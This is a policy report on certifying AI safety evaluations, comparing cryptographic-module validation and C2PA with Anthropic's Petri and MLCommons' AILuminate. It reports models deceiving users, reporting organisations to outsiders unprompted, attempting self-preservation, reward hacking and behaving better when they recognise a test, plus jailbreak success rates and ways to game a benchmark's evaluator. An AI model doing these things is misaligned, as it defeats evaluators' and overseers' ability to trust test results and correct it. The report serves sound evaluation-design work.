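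Some failures lie outside the certificate's scope. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* discusses flaws that the security company Binarly found in U-Boot, a program that starts up many devices and checks their software. Several products with validated modules depend on versions of U-Boot that the certificate does not cover. Hurst, who wrote the post, discloses that he advises Binarly. Other flaws have turned up in validated products. *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), a post on the security blog 808bits, lists several, including a weakness that the required self-tests caused in a YubiKey login device. Another example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST approved and later withdrew over fears of a backdoor. A product using it would be unsafe even if a laboratory confirmed that the generator was implemented perfectly.

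NIST can withdraw a certificate by revoking it or by moving it to the Historical list. Agencies may not use a module whose validation NIST has revoked, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. They should not buy modules on the Historical list, but an agency already using one may keep it after weighing the risk. NIST can also use the list to retire a whole method at once. *Archived Notices* records that at the end of 2017 NIST moved modules there if they used an outdated way of encrypting keys. Vendors had six months to correct the paperwork if the module itself needed no change. The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates also became Historical on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Only FIPS 140-3 modules now qualify for new federal purchases.

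### C2PA and its trust list

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) began in 2021 with six organisations, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that provides standards groups with an existing legal structure. According to an unofficial copy of C2PA's (2025) membership agreement, all members may join working groups, but only the top tier may sit on the steering committee. Companies that help to write the specification can also sell products that need to meet it.

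A product that follows the C2PA specification attaches a signed record to a photo, video or other file, describing where it came from and how it was edited. Other software, called a validator, checks the signature and whether the record still matches the file. The signature is only useful if the validator can identify who issued the certificate behind it, so C2PA keeps a trust list of approved certification authorities, the companies that issue signing certificates. C2PA created an official list in its 2024 specification, but C2PA (2025) acknowledges that until recently it maintained the list internally and unofficially. The conformance programme now manages the list.

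To join the C2PA conformance programme, a company must describe its product's security design, including how it generates and stores signing keys and prevents misuse, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. If C2PA accepts the product and adds it to a public list, the company can get a signing certificate from an authority on the trust list. The certificate records the product's assurance level, which C2PA says reflects how much scrutiny the product passed. The second level requires stronger controls, such as hardware-protected keys. Google, a member of the steering committee, had already reached the highest level when the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* introduced the programme.

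C2PA's checks are weaker than those for cryptographic modules. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reported that the programme would open in June 2025 with companies asserting their own conformance, and that independent attestation would follow. The programme would also start with two assurance levels, while slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025) that November listed four. Starting with self-assertion let C2PA admit products without first building a network of accredited laboratories, but buyers have to rely more on what the applicant declares.

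C2PA's design allows it to withdraw trust from one product or from many. A certification authority can revoke the certificate of a single faulty product. If C2PA removed the authority from the trust list, conforming validators would stop trusting every product that authority serves, including those without faults. In September 2025, when the conformance programme was only a few months old, the signing system in Nikon's Z6 III camera failed. *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026*, a blog post by the company SoftwareSeni, attributes the failure to the way the camera handled its keys.

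A picture with a valid signature can still mislead, since a conforming camera can photograph a staged scene. Kaye and Dixon, in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a World Privacy Forum report, warn that people may distrust a file merely because it has no C2PA record. C2PA acknowledges in its own study of possible harms that the system could make people lose control over their personal information and help others suppress speech. Kaye and Dixon did not review the conformance programme, so their criticism concerns the trust model as a whole, and better product testing would not resolve it.

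### What an AI evaluation could copy

Accredited laboratories are the easiest part to carry over to AI safety evaluations, and a scheme owner that doesn't sell AI models could review their reports. The laboratories could build their own test harnesses or share a certified open-source one, much as vendors reuse OpenSSL's cryptographic module. Sharing would be cheaper, but a bug in the common harness would affect the results of every laboratory using it.

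Certificates for AI evaluations should also name exact versions. A certificate for HelpCheck's software would have to cover the harness, the prompts and the judge model together. The scheme owner would need either a frozen copy of the judge model or a rule that suspends the certificate when the developer updates that model.

A thirteen-month review would be too slow for a chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks. A HelpCheck scheme could certify the evaluation software, which changes less often, and let accredited laboratories report on each new chatbot immediately. The scheme would also need a fast process for repairs. A laboratory could correct a misnamed file, rerun a fixed set of checks and publish the change the same day, but a new judge model would need a fuller review.

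NIST's distinction between Historical and revoked certificates would be useful too. If HelpCheck's hidden prompts leaked, that version of the test would become Historical, because scores from before the leak would still be informative but nobody should use the old prompts to approve a new chatbot. If a laboratory had invented its results, the scheme owner should revoke them.

Testing against known answers carries over to the dummy chatbot, whose replies are fixed, but for a judge model marking real answers, a scheme can only limit the error rate. Suppose HelpCheck requires a judge to agree with human raters on 98% of answers, and a laboratory checks this with a random sample of 500. A judge that exactly meets the requirement will make 10 mistakes on average. If the laboratory allows no more than 10, it will fail that judge about 42% of the time. If it allows 15, that judge will pass about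 95% of the time, but a judge with twice the error rate will also pass about 15% of the time. A larger sample would distinguish the two judges more reliably but require more human rating.

Cryptography has a similar problem with the physical sources of randomness that modules use to make keys. Their output should be unpredictable, so no list of correct outputs can exist. NIST validates these sources separately, for a fee of $5,500. An evaluation scheme could likewise certify each judge model, with its measured error rate, separately from the harness that uses it.

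Neither scheme offers a way to handle a chatbot that behaves differently when it detects a test. A cipher processes a laboratory's message exactly as it processes a customer's, but a chatbot may detect signs that a prompt is artificial, such as an implausible company name, and refuse a request that it would have helped a customer with. HelpCheck's software would record the refusal correctly, but the resulting score would be misleadingly low. The specification would need a further check, such as comparing refusals in the test with refusals of similar requests from real users. Normally only the developer holds those users' conversations, so the laboratory would need access to them as well as to the model.

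## Anthropic's handovers: the Model Context Protocol and Petri

NIST can run its cryptography programme without a conflict of interest partly because it sells no cryptographic modules. A test developed inside an AI company can be free of that conflict only if the company gives it up. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has handed over two projects. In December 2025 it gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a specification for connecting AI models to outside tools, to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. In May 2026 it gave Petri, a tool for testing how models behave, to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

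Anthropic handed MCP to a foundation with many member companies and Petri to a single organisation. MCP is not a safety evaluation, but comparing the two handovers shows how much the choice of recipient matters.

### What a transfer moves

Suppose Larch decides to give HelpCheck to a nonprofit. The handover has several parts, and Larch could keep some control through any of them.

| Part | How Larch hands it over | How Larch could keep control |
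|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the text and code | Assigns it, or grants an open licence | Licenses only the current version |
| Name | Assigns the trademark | Lends the name under a licence it can end |
| Code repository, website and download page | Transfers the accounts | Stays on as an administrator |
| Authority over changes | Agrees a charter that gives others the votes | Reserves a veto or most of the board seats |
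| Hidden prompts | Delivers the file and deletes its own copy | Keeps a copy |
| People and money | Lets the nonprofit hire its own engineers and find its own funders | Employs all the engineers or provides all the money |

If HelpCheck is already under an open licence, the copyright may be the least important part of the handover, because the nonprofit could copy the text anyway. The accounts matter more from day to day, because laboratories that update their software will get whatever the account holder publishes, including a new scoring rule.

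Because Larch's staff have seen the hidden prompts, the nonprofit would need to write new ones and run some older chatbots on both sets to see how scores on the two compare. It would also need engineers who understand the judge model. If those engineers all still work for Larch, the nonprofit's board may approve whatever they propose, even if it has every formal power.

Anthropic wrote that it had "donated" MCP but had "handed over" the development of Petri. Handing over development changes who does the work, but does not settle who owns the copyright or the name.

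### MCP and the Agentic AI Foundation

Before MCP, the maker of a calendar app might have had to write a separate connector for every chatbot. With MCP, it writes one "server" that offers the calendar's functions, and any AI application with an MCP "client" can use it. Anthropic published the protocol in 2024, and its competitors adopted it.

The Linux Foundation created the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on 9 December 2025 to look after MCP and two other projects. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF’s First Quarter Success Story*, describes how the AAIF divided power in its first months. He chairs its governing board and works for Amazon Web Services.

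The governing board sets the foundation's direction and decides how its projects are governed. It has appointed a technical committee, which defines the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals to join. The eight platinum members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each have one seat on the committee. Gold members, a lower tier, gained a representative on the board in January 2026. By late February, 138 of the foundation's 146 members had no seat on the technical committee. Those members could join working groups on subjects such as security and identity, and anyone could watch the committee's meetings. Nalley writes that a platinum member chairs each working group, but also that gold members chair some.

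A platinum member therefore has a say over which projects join the foundation, which is different from a vote on the text of MCP. In February the members were still discussing how to divide decisions between the board and the committee. Nalley expected formal governance models to define how MCP and the other projects make changes.

Anthropic's engineers have stayed involved in MCP. Nalley describes Paul Carleton, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, as a core maintainer of the protocol. Anthropic has one of eight seats on the technical committee, but it may have more influence than that over the protocol because its staff have worked on it the longest.

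Nalley attributes MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display forms and charts inside a chat, to the move to neutral governance. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, and both ChatGPT and Claude support it. But it launched on 26 January, only seven weeks after the foundation, so Anthropic probably still controlled MCP when much of the work began.

The maintainers have also proposed conformance tests as part of their response to a security problem. In many older systems, a developer registers an application with a service before the two can exchange data. MCP lets clients and servers connect without any prior contact, which an attacker can exploit to trick a user into granting access. A tester could check for this weakness by posing as a client with false identity details and seeing whether the server rejects it. As when testing a cipher, the tester knows the correct response in advance.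 A server that passes could still offer a harmful tool, because the protocol governs only how clients and servers communicate.

Companies that share MCP have a good reason to keep its rules strict, because if one ignores the specification, its product may fail to connect to the others and its customers will notice. Safety tests have no such penalty. If the companies that maintain a test agree to drop a difficult hazard, all their products will keep working and more of them will pass. A governance structure that suits MCP may therefore be too weak for a safety evaluation. This is relevant to the Appia Foundation, another Linux Foundation project, whose members write criteria for assessing AI.

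### How Petri works

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the tool as a way to look for worrying behaviour without building each test by hand. Researchers would otherwise have to write a scenario, create fake files and tools for the model to use, run the conversation and read hundreds of transcripts. Petri gives most of this work to two other AI models:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, usually a paragraph that describes a situation and the behaviour to look for.
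2. The auditor model turns the seed into a test. It invents a user, writes the target model's background instructions, makes up tools and begins a conversation.
3. The target model, which is the one under test, replies. The auditor adapts to its answers, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach.
4. The judge model picks out important passages from the transcript, then uses them to write a summary and score the target from 1 to 10 on a list of behaviours, such as deceiving the user.

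Petri's auditor is software, not an auditing firm that checks an evaluator's work. The main example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* is a seed that tells the auditor to play a user who is near the start of a manic episode and doesn't realise it. The auditor tries to get the target to support the user's irrational or destructive plans. If the target declines, the auditor rewinds and tries again.

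This makes Petri fast. Anthropic once spent more than an afternoon building a test of how much a model's final answer depends on its written reasoning. Recreating it with Petri took about 15 minutes. But unlike HelpCheck's list of prompts, a seed does not fix the questions. Two models tested from the same seed may have quite different conversations, and one may get a harder test because the auditor happened to find a better line of argument.

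### The launch test

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. Five models took turns as auditor, so each target had 555 conversations. The same five then judged every conversation, producing 2,775 sets of scores per target. Two of the five came from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the safest results on most measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic found concerning, most often in extreme simulated scenarios. In separate experiments, Anthropic placed models inside fictional organisations and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the organisations' files. Models were more likely to report the wrongdoing to outsiders if they were working autonomously and the organisation's leaders were involved. Some also tried to expose conduct that the files described as harmless, such as dumping clean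 water into the ocean.

Petri's results in the harmless cases suggest that some models were reacting more to the story of a cover-up than to any actual harm. A fixed list of questions about whistleblowing might have missed this.

The rankings deserve less confidence. Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS 120B often failed to use tools correctly when Anthropic accessed them through an outside service, which made their results harder to interpret. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it confused its role with the target's in about 10% of conversations and made at least one malformed tool request in about 30%.

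The judges had problems too. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, while agreeing with them more closely about other companies' models. Another OpenAI judge, o4-mini, tended to give either a 1 or a 10. Anthropic had written the judge's instructions with its own Claude Opus 4.1 in mind, which may have put the other judges at a disadvantage. When the same judge scored a transcript twice, its two scores typically correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85. Averaging over five judges reduces the effect of any one, but the results still depend on which five are chosen, and the companies behind Grok-4 and Kimi K2 had no model on the panel.

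Anthropic warned that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because they average over many seeds that were never meant to provoke the behaviour in question. Suppose only 10 of the 111 seeds are meant to provoke deception, and the model deceives in five of them. If the judge counts deceptions, the rate is 5 in 111, or 4.5%. Adding 59 seeds about other subjects would lower it to 5 in 170, or 2.9%, even though the model hadn't changed. A pass mark would make no sense unless the specification also fixed the list of seeds.

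Anthropic called Petri's seeds and scoring categories examples rather than recommendations and encouraged researchers to change them. It also wrote that Petri was not primarily built to be a benchmark or a substitute for careful human review.

### Making the tests harder to recognise

Early versions of Petri contained many clues that could let a model recognise a test and behave better than usual. Some messages carried dates from 2024, before the end of the target's training data. The auditor also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people in a large collection of real chats, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Anthropic thought Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for behaviour in extreme scenarios, such as attempts at self-preservation, were probably slightly too low for this reason.

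Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make tests harder to detect. Two months later, in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor material from real products, including system prompts (a model's standing instructions), tool definitions and code. They used a "realism win rate" to measure how hard it was to tell the transcripts from real use. In audits for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the models' rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. The artificial setting may not have been affecting this behaviour much, or the improved tests may still have been too easy to recognise.

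Petri 3.0, released with the handover in May 2026, separated the auditor's software from the target's, so that researchers can change one without the other. It also gained an add-on called Dish. In an ordinary Petri test, the auditor writes the target's instructions and invents its tools. Meridian Labs' *Dish* describes tests that run inside real coding products (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI). The product supplies its own instructions and tools, and the auditor plays a human user.

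Dish makes the developer's own product part of the harness. The result should be closer to what customers will see, but it applies to a particular version of the product as well as the model. Two models tested in different products would also have different instructions and tools, so a gap between their scores could come from the models or from those differences. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed how large this effect can be.

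Petri 3.0 also works with Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic. Petri tests for many kinds of behaviour, whereas Bloom generates tests for one chosen behaviour and measures it in more depth. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* recommends Bloom to researchers who want to measure a single behaviour reproducibly. A standard with a pass mark would therefore probably be based on Bloom, after researchers had used Petri to decide which behaviours to measure.

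### Who runs Meridian Labs

J.J. Allaire, a founder at Meridian, previously worked for the British government as a staff engineer at UK AISI (Allaire, 2024, *Case Study*), where he led the development of Inspect, a software framework for running AI evaluations. Petri has used Inspect from the start, so Anthropic gave Petri to people who already knew the software it runs on.

UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024, and UK AISI's *Inspect* now credits both the institute and Meridian with developing it. Many other evaluators depend on it. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main code.

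The two organisations also worked together on Scout, a tool for analysing transcripts. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, it can detect problems such as badly configured test environments, refusals and signs that a model knew it was being tested. Evaluators could use it to look for faults like the misnamed file in the joint government hacking tests. The US government has a smaller role in the project through NIST, which helped the developers design some features.

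UK AISI used an early version of Petri when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says UK AISI later made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models are inclined to sabotage AI research. UK AISI's Red Team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems and their safeguards, now develops Petri with Meridian.

Meridian therefore has close working ties to the British government and inherited its best-known alignment test from an AI company. When Anthropic announced the handover, it did not name Meridian's funders or board members, which outsiders would need to know to judge Meridian's independence. If AI companies provided most of Meridian's income, they could influence its work without a vote.

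### Whether the handover makes results neutral

Anthropic argues that the move will help keep Petri independent of any AI laboratory, so that people inside and outside the industry will see its results as neutral and credible. This is partly right. Before the handover, a rival could reasonably suspect that Anthropic would drop a scoring category on which Claude did badly. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, notes that Anthropic has given up direct control of a tool it uses to assess its own models. Meridian now decides what goes into the official version.

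But a Petri result also depends on who runs the test. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even after handing the software to Meridian, Anthropic can choose the auditor, judge, seeds and scoring categories when it tests its next model, and decide which results to publish. A test by an independent laboratory would be a stronger check than Anthropic's own, even if the laboratory used the version from before the handover.

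Control of the scoring rubric, the judge's written guidance on what each score means, is similarly divided. Meridian publishes a default rubric with 38 categories, up from 36 at launch, and users can select from these, rewrite them or supply their own set. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, users also choose the models for each role and can adjust settings such as reasoning effort separately. Two companies could therefore both truthfully report that their models did well on Petri without sharing any scoring categories.

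Defaults still influence people who don't change them. The main example in Meridian's documentation tests an OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, with one Claude model as the auditor and another as the judge. Anyone who copies it will have Anthropic's models question and score a competitor's. This isn't evidence that Meridian favours Anthropic, and users can change the models in seconds, but the choice matters, as shown by GPT-5's leniency towards OpenAI's models.

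Open code probably adds more credibility than the change of steward. If Anthropic reports that a released model rarely deceives users, a sceptic can run the same seeds with a different judge. The sceptic needs Anthropic to disclose its settings and must pay for the test. Running the full set of more than 170 seeds takes a few hours and, in Meridian's words, "a non-trivial API spend". An unreleased model is harder to check, because outsiders need the developer's permission to use it.

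Because Petri's built-in seeds are public, any developer can train a model to behave well in those scenarios. The auditor improvises, which makes exact memorisation less useful, but a model could still learn to recognise a scenario by its details, such as a hospital administrator with a suspicious configuration file. An evaluator who needs a trustworthy result would want held-out seeds, which somebody would have to own.

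### Open code and a stable specification

Anyone can read Petri's code, but the code keeps changing. Meridian Labs lists a series of small releases after version 3.0.0, and several of them could affect a score:

- Version 3.0.3 let users add their own text to the judge's instructions.
- Version 3.0.4 replaced parts of the software that connect the auditor to the target, so users who had built custom targets had to adapt them.
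- Version 3.0.5 fixed the way the auditor describes its invented tools, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok had rejected some of the descriptions.
- Version 3.0.6 changed what happens when the judge refuses to score a conversation. Petri now saves the transcript and leaves the score blank, where previously the error stopped that test.
- Version 3.0.8 updated compaction, the shortening of long conversations that helped to raise GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

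These are sensible changes for a research tool, and users can still get the Petri 2.0 code. But each one raises a question that would have to be settled in the specification for a standard. For example, suppose a model behaves dangerously in 10 of 100 conversations, and the judge refuses to score 5 of those 10 because their content is too harmful. Leaving out the blank scores gives 5 dangerous conversations in 95, or 5.3%. Counting them as failures gives 10%, provided the judge didn't refuse to score any harmless conversations.

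Neither Anthropic nor Meridian describes any scheme for certifying Petri runs. A scheme owner could create one by publishing a fixed profile that specifies the software version, the seeds, the exact auditor and judge models, the number of repeated runs, and a rule for blank scores. Laboratories could still use Petri however they liked for research, but only runs that followed the profile could carry the certified name.

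Checking that a laboratory had followed the profile would take two tests. For the judge, the scheme owner could send every laboratory the same 200 recorded conversations, which people had already scored, and check that the results fall within a set tolerance. Recorded conversations would not work for the auditor, because it has to react to the target. Each laboratory could instead run the auditor several times against the same frozen reference model and compare the spread of scores. A laboratory whose auditor stopped after the first refusal would probably report unusually low scores for bad behaviour, even with a perfect judge.

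### One expert steward or a standards body

Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian, but neither describes an arrangement that would give ownership to a multi-party standards body. UK AISI's Red Team works on the tool, and outsiders may suggest changes or make their own versions, but contributing to the code does not give them the right to block Meridian's next release. MCP is closer to shared control because several companies have seats in the foundation that hosts it, although the project's own rules determine who can change the protocol's text.

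There is a good case for leaving Petri with one expert organisation. Models change quickly, and the tests must keep up. A committee might take months to approve the fix for Gemini and Grok, and until then nobody could test those models properly. Meridian also works on Inspect and Scout, so it can change all three together when a new kind of agent needs different software. A larger group might produce a compromise rubric that avoids any judgement its members dislike. Anthropic expected reasonable people to disagree about what counts as misaligned behaviour, and a research tool can allow for this by letting each user write their own rubric.

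That freedom is less useful when a regulator or a customer needs one answer. Somebody then has to decide whether a model that reports its employer to the authorities has behaved badly, and a small technical nonprofit has no special claim to decide that for everyone. Mitchell makes the related point that open tools don't settle what behaviour is acceptable. A developer whose model fails would also want to be able to appeal to someone other than the organisation that wrote the test.

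Concentration is also a practical risk, because METR, UK AISI and users of Petri all rely on Inspect and so share any bug in it. If Meridian lost its funding, others could copy and maintain the code, but they would need engineers who understood it. Several versions might then compete, with no agreement on which one produced the official score.

Meridian could keep developing the software at its own pace, while a separate body in which developers, governments, independent researchers and the public had votes approved a fixed profile once or twice a year. The profile would lag behind the newest version of Petri, so an evaluator might find a serious problem that the official test missed. The rules would need to let evaluators report such findings alongside the official score. Otherwise, a developer could cite its passing result and ignore them.

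## AILuminate: a benchmark owned by an industry consortium

AI companies and academics have already written one safety test together, AILuminate, which grades how well chatbots resist requests for harmful help. It belongs to MLCommons, a nonprofit association that also runs MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers train and run AI models. AILuminate has the same main parts as the invented HelpCheck, including a hazard list, hidden prompts and an automated judge. MLCommons sells no chatbots, but several chatbot sellers help write and pay for the test.

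### From speed tests to safety grades

The MLPerf community formed in 2018, and MLCommons grew out of it in 2020. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's technical paper, explains that the MLCommons board balances large companies, small companies and academia. MLCommons is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for trade associations. It released a trial version of the safety benchmark in 2024 and version 1.0 later that year. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that develops open-source tools for testing AI, helped with the benchmark and leads the Chinese-language version.

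Anyone may join the working group that designs AILuminate, though most participants are researchers and engineers. For version 1.0, they split into eight teams with volunteer leaders and made design decisions by consensus, including which hazards to include. Contractors for MLCommons made most of the business and infrastructure decisions. A company that makes chatbots could therefore take part in choosing the hazards, but it did not run the official test.

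The paper's contributors include employees of NVIDIA, Meta, Google, Intel and Qualcomm, academics from many universities, and a member of the European Commission's AI Office. The working group's three chairs are from Google, Stanford University and Eindhoven University of Technology. Ghosh and colleagues also mention corporate sponsors but don't name them or say how much they gave.

### How the test works

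The assessment standard, which is the main part of the specification, sorts 12 hazards into three groups:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas.
- **Nonphysical:** nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, and privacy.
- **Contextual:** sexual content, and specialised advice on health, law, money or elections. These may be harmless in some products.

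For most crimes, a chatbot may describe the act but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. A chatbot may give specialised advice if it adds a disclaimer, and the raters ignore whether the advice is correct. So wrong advice about a medicine would pass if the chatbot also told the user to see a doctor.

MLCommons considered more than 25 possible suppliers of prompts and hired three. Each language has 24,000 prompts, which MLCommons divides at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 12,000 prompts and 1,000 per hazard. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks directly for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and tries an excuse, such as claiming to be a researcher. None imitates an expert attacker who adjusts each message to the chatbot's last reply. Every test is a single question and answer, so a chatbot that gives harmful answers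 only after a long conversation could still do well.

MLCommons' ModelBench software sends the prompts to the chatbot and passes its answers to an evaluator. The evaluator combines several judge models, because a single judge might favour models from its own developer, as GPT-5 did when scoring OpenAI's models in the Petri tests. To train some of the judges, MLCommons hired two companies to rate a sample of chatbot answers. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided whether it was unsafe.

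Each judge estimates the probability that an answer is safe. The designers also use the entropy of that estimate, a measure of how undecided the judge is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the two verdicts, safe and unsafe. A judge that gives "safe" a 95% probability has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. At 60% the entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1, and the judge is more likely to be wrong. Changing the threshold makes a judge more or less cautious, for example by treating a high-entropy "safe" as "unsafe". MLCommons then combines the judges' verdicts with a secret rule, which it chose mainly to avoid marking unsafe answers as safe and to give repeatable results.

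### Working out a grade

AILuminate turns the percentage of unsafe answers into one of five grades. Only the top grade has a fixed threshold, and the others depend on the score of a reference system. MLCommons sets that score by taking the two best-scoring models that are fairly open and have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and using the worse of their scores.

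Suppose those two models give unsafe answers to 0.8% and 1.0% of the prompts. The reference rate is then 1.0%, or 120 answers in 12,000, and the grades work out as follows:

| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers in 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% unsafe | 0–12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13–60 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 61–179 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate | 180–359 |
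| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more | 360 or more |

If the evaluator marks 168 answers from Larch's chatbot as unsafe, the chatbot's unsafe rate is 168 ÷ 12,000 = 1.4%. That is 1.4 times the reference rate, so the chatbot gets a Good. If the small open models later improve and the reference rate falls to 0.7%, the same 168 answers will be twice the reference rate and the grade will drop to Fair. MLCommons intends the standard to rise as models improve.

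Each hazard also has its own reference rate and grade, and the pass mark can be easy to meet when the reference models do badly. If the reference rate for hate were 10%, a chatbot that gave hateful answers to 14% of the hate prompts would still get a Good. MLCommons describes Good as the "minimum acceptable level of safety" given the state of the art, but a customer might well find that level unacceptable.

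Ghosh and colleagues think that evaluator error is the largest source of uncertainty in the grades, ahead of sampling error and random variation in a chatbot's answers. Because they designed the evaluator to miss few unsafe answers, it raises many false alarms about harmless ones. They do not give either error rate as a percentage. A checklist in the same paper records that the evaluator reliably has a low rate of false alarms, which contradicts the main text.

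The paper argues that false alarms have less effect on grades because they also raise the reference rate, but they can still change a grade. Suppose the evaluator catches every unsafe answer but also flags 0.8% of the harmless ones. About 95 of Larch's 168 flagged answers would then be false alarms and 73 would be real. For the reference system, 96 of the 120 would be false alarms and 24 would be real. Larch's chatbot would give three times as many unsafe answers as the reference and should get a Poor, but the false alarms would raise its grade to Good.

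The same errors could deny a perfectly safe chatbot the top grade, Excellent, if the evaluator wrongly flagged more than 12 of its 12,000 answers. Readers cannot tell whether this happens without the error rates. Publishing those rates for each tested chatbot would not reveal anything about how the judges work.

### Published grades and jailbreaks

No chatbot earned an Excellent rating on version 1.0, according to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists six models rated Very Good, all from 2024. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large were tested with external safety filters, while Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE and Phi 4 were tested without them. Stanford HAI warns that the two groups are not directly comparable.

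Those grades reflect how a chatbot responds to people who make little effort to get round its safeguards. MLCommons has a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. The benchmark tests the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak, using the same evaluator both times. MLCommons calls the difference between the two rates of safe answers the "Resilience Gap". A chatbot that answers safely 95% of the time normally and 80% of the time under attack has a gap of 15 percentage points.

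MLCommons reports that in the draft version, 0.5, all 39 models did worse under attack than in the ordinary test. It withheld the models' names because the method was still in development. The ordinary test used 1,200 prompts that MLCommons had already published, so some developers could have trained on them. A model that had learned to refuse those prompts would look safer in the ordinary test, which could exaggerate its drop in safety under attack.

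*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), released in October, found that jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. In some cases the gap was close to zero or negative, so the evaluator found about as many unsafe answers under attack as without it, or fewer. MLCommons plans to investigate these cases with a better evaluator and more human ratings, and to draw on the official AILuminate prompts when choosing which requests to test.

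A determined attacker could succeed much more often than a fixed list of jailbreaks. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval built a tool that changes its approach after each failed attempt. The success rate of its prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of changes. Methods that worked against one chatbot were often less effective against another, so a jailbreak list that seems hard for one company's model to resist may be easy for a competitor's.

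### What is open and what is secret

MLCommons publishes some parts of AILuminate and closely guards others:

| Part | Who can see or use it |
|---|---|
| Assessment standard | Anyone can read it |
| ModelBench software | Anyone, under an open-source licence |
| Demo set of 1,200 prompts | Anyone, under an open licence |
| Full practice set of 12,000 prompts | People who request it |
| Official set of 12,000 prompts | MLCommons, and the companies whose servers receive them during a test |
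| Official evaluator | MLCommons, which also uses it in an online practice test |
| Name and logo | Others may use them to report official results or refer to the benchmark |

MLCommons describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public, but Ghosh and colleagues say that only the 10% in the demo set are openly available. MLCommons owns all the prompts. It withholds the evaluator's training data even from its members, so an employee of a member company should not be able to give it to their employer.

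Keeping the evaluator secret may be even more important than hiding the prompts. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer with a copy of the evaluator could build it into its own chatbot. The developer could then check every answer with the evaluator and replace any it flagged with a refusal. The chatbot would get a perfect score, but any harmful answers that the evaluator failed to recognise would still reach customers.

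The official prompts are harder to keep secret, because a chatbot has to receive them to answer. If the chatbot runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives all 12,000. MLCommons therefore warns companies against recording or sharing the prompts. It also has reserve prompts that it can add to the official set later. If a chatbot does much better on the old prompts than on the new ones, its developer has probably trained on the old ones.

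The online practice test could also weaken the evaluator's secrecy. MLCommons lets developers see how practice tests classify individual prompts. If they can also see this for the online test, Larch could collect thousands of verdicts and train its own model to imitate the official evaluator. Limiting the number of practice runs would slow this down.

### What secrecy costs an outsider

Suppose a university team doubts the grade of "Good" that Larch's chatbot received. The team can request the practice prompts and score the chatbot's answers with an open judge, such as Meta's Llama Guard. MLCommons expects this to give broadly the same results as the official test in most circumstances. But if the team finds twice as many unsafe answers, it cannot tell whether the cause is the prompts, the judge or an update to the chatbot. Larch cannot help much, because it receives only the final grades,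 not a list of the official prompts its chatbot failed.

The team also faces a rule against publishing its findings. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publicising unofficial results, including results from the openly licensed demo set, or comparing AILuminate scores with scores from other benchmarks. These are conditions for using the trademark, and MLCommons might struggle to enforce them against a researcher who referred to the benchmark accurately, but they could still discourage researchers from publishing.

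MLCommons has a good reason to stop companies from advertising a practice score as an official grade, but a narrower rule would be enough. The guidelines already let a company share practice results internally if it labels them unofficial and names the test. MLCommons could let researchers publish practice results on the same terms.

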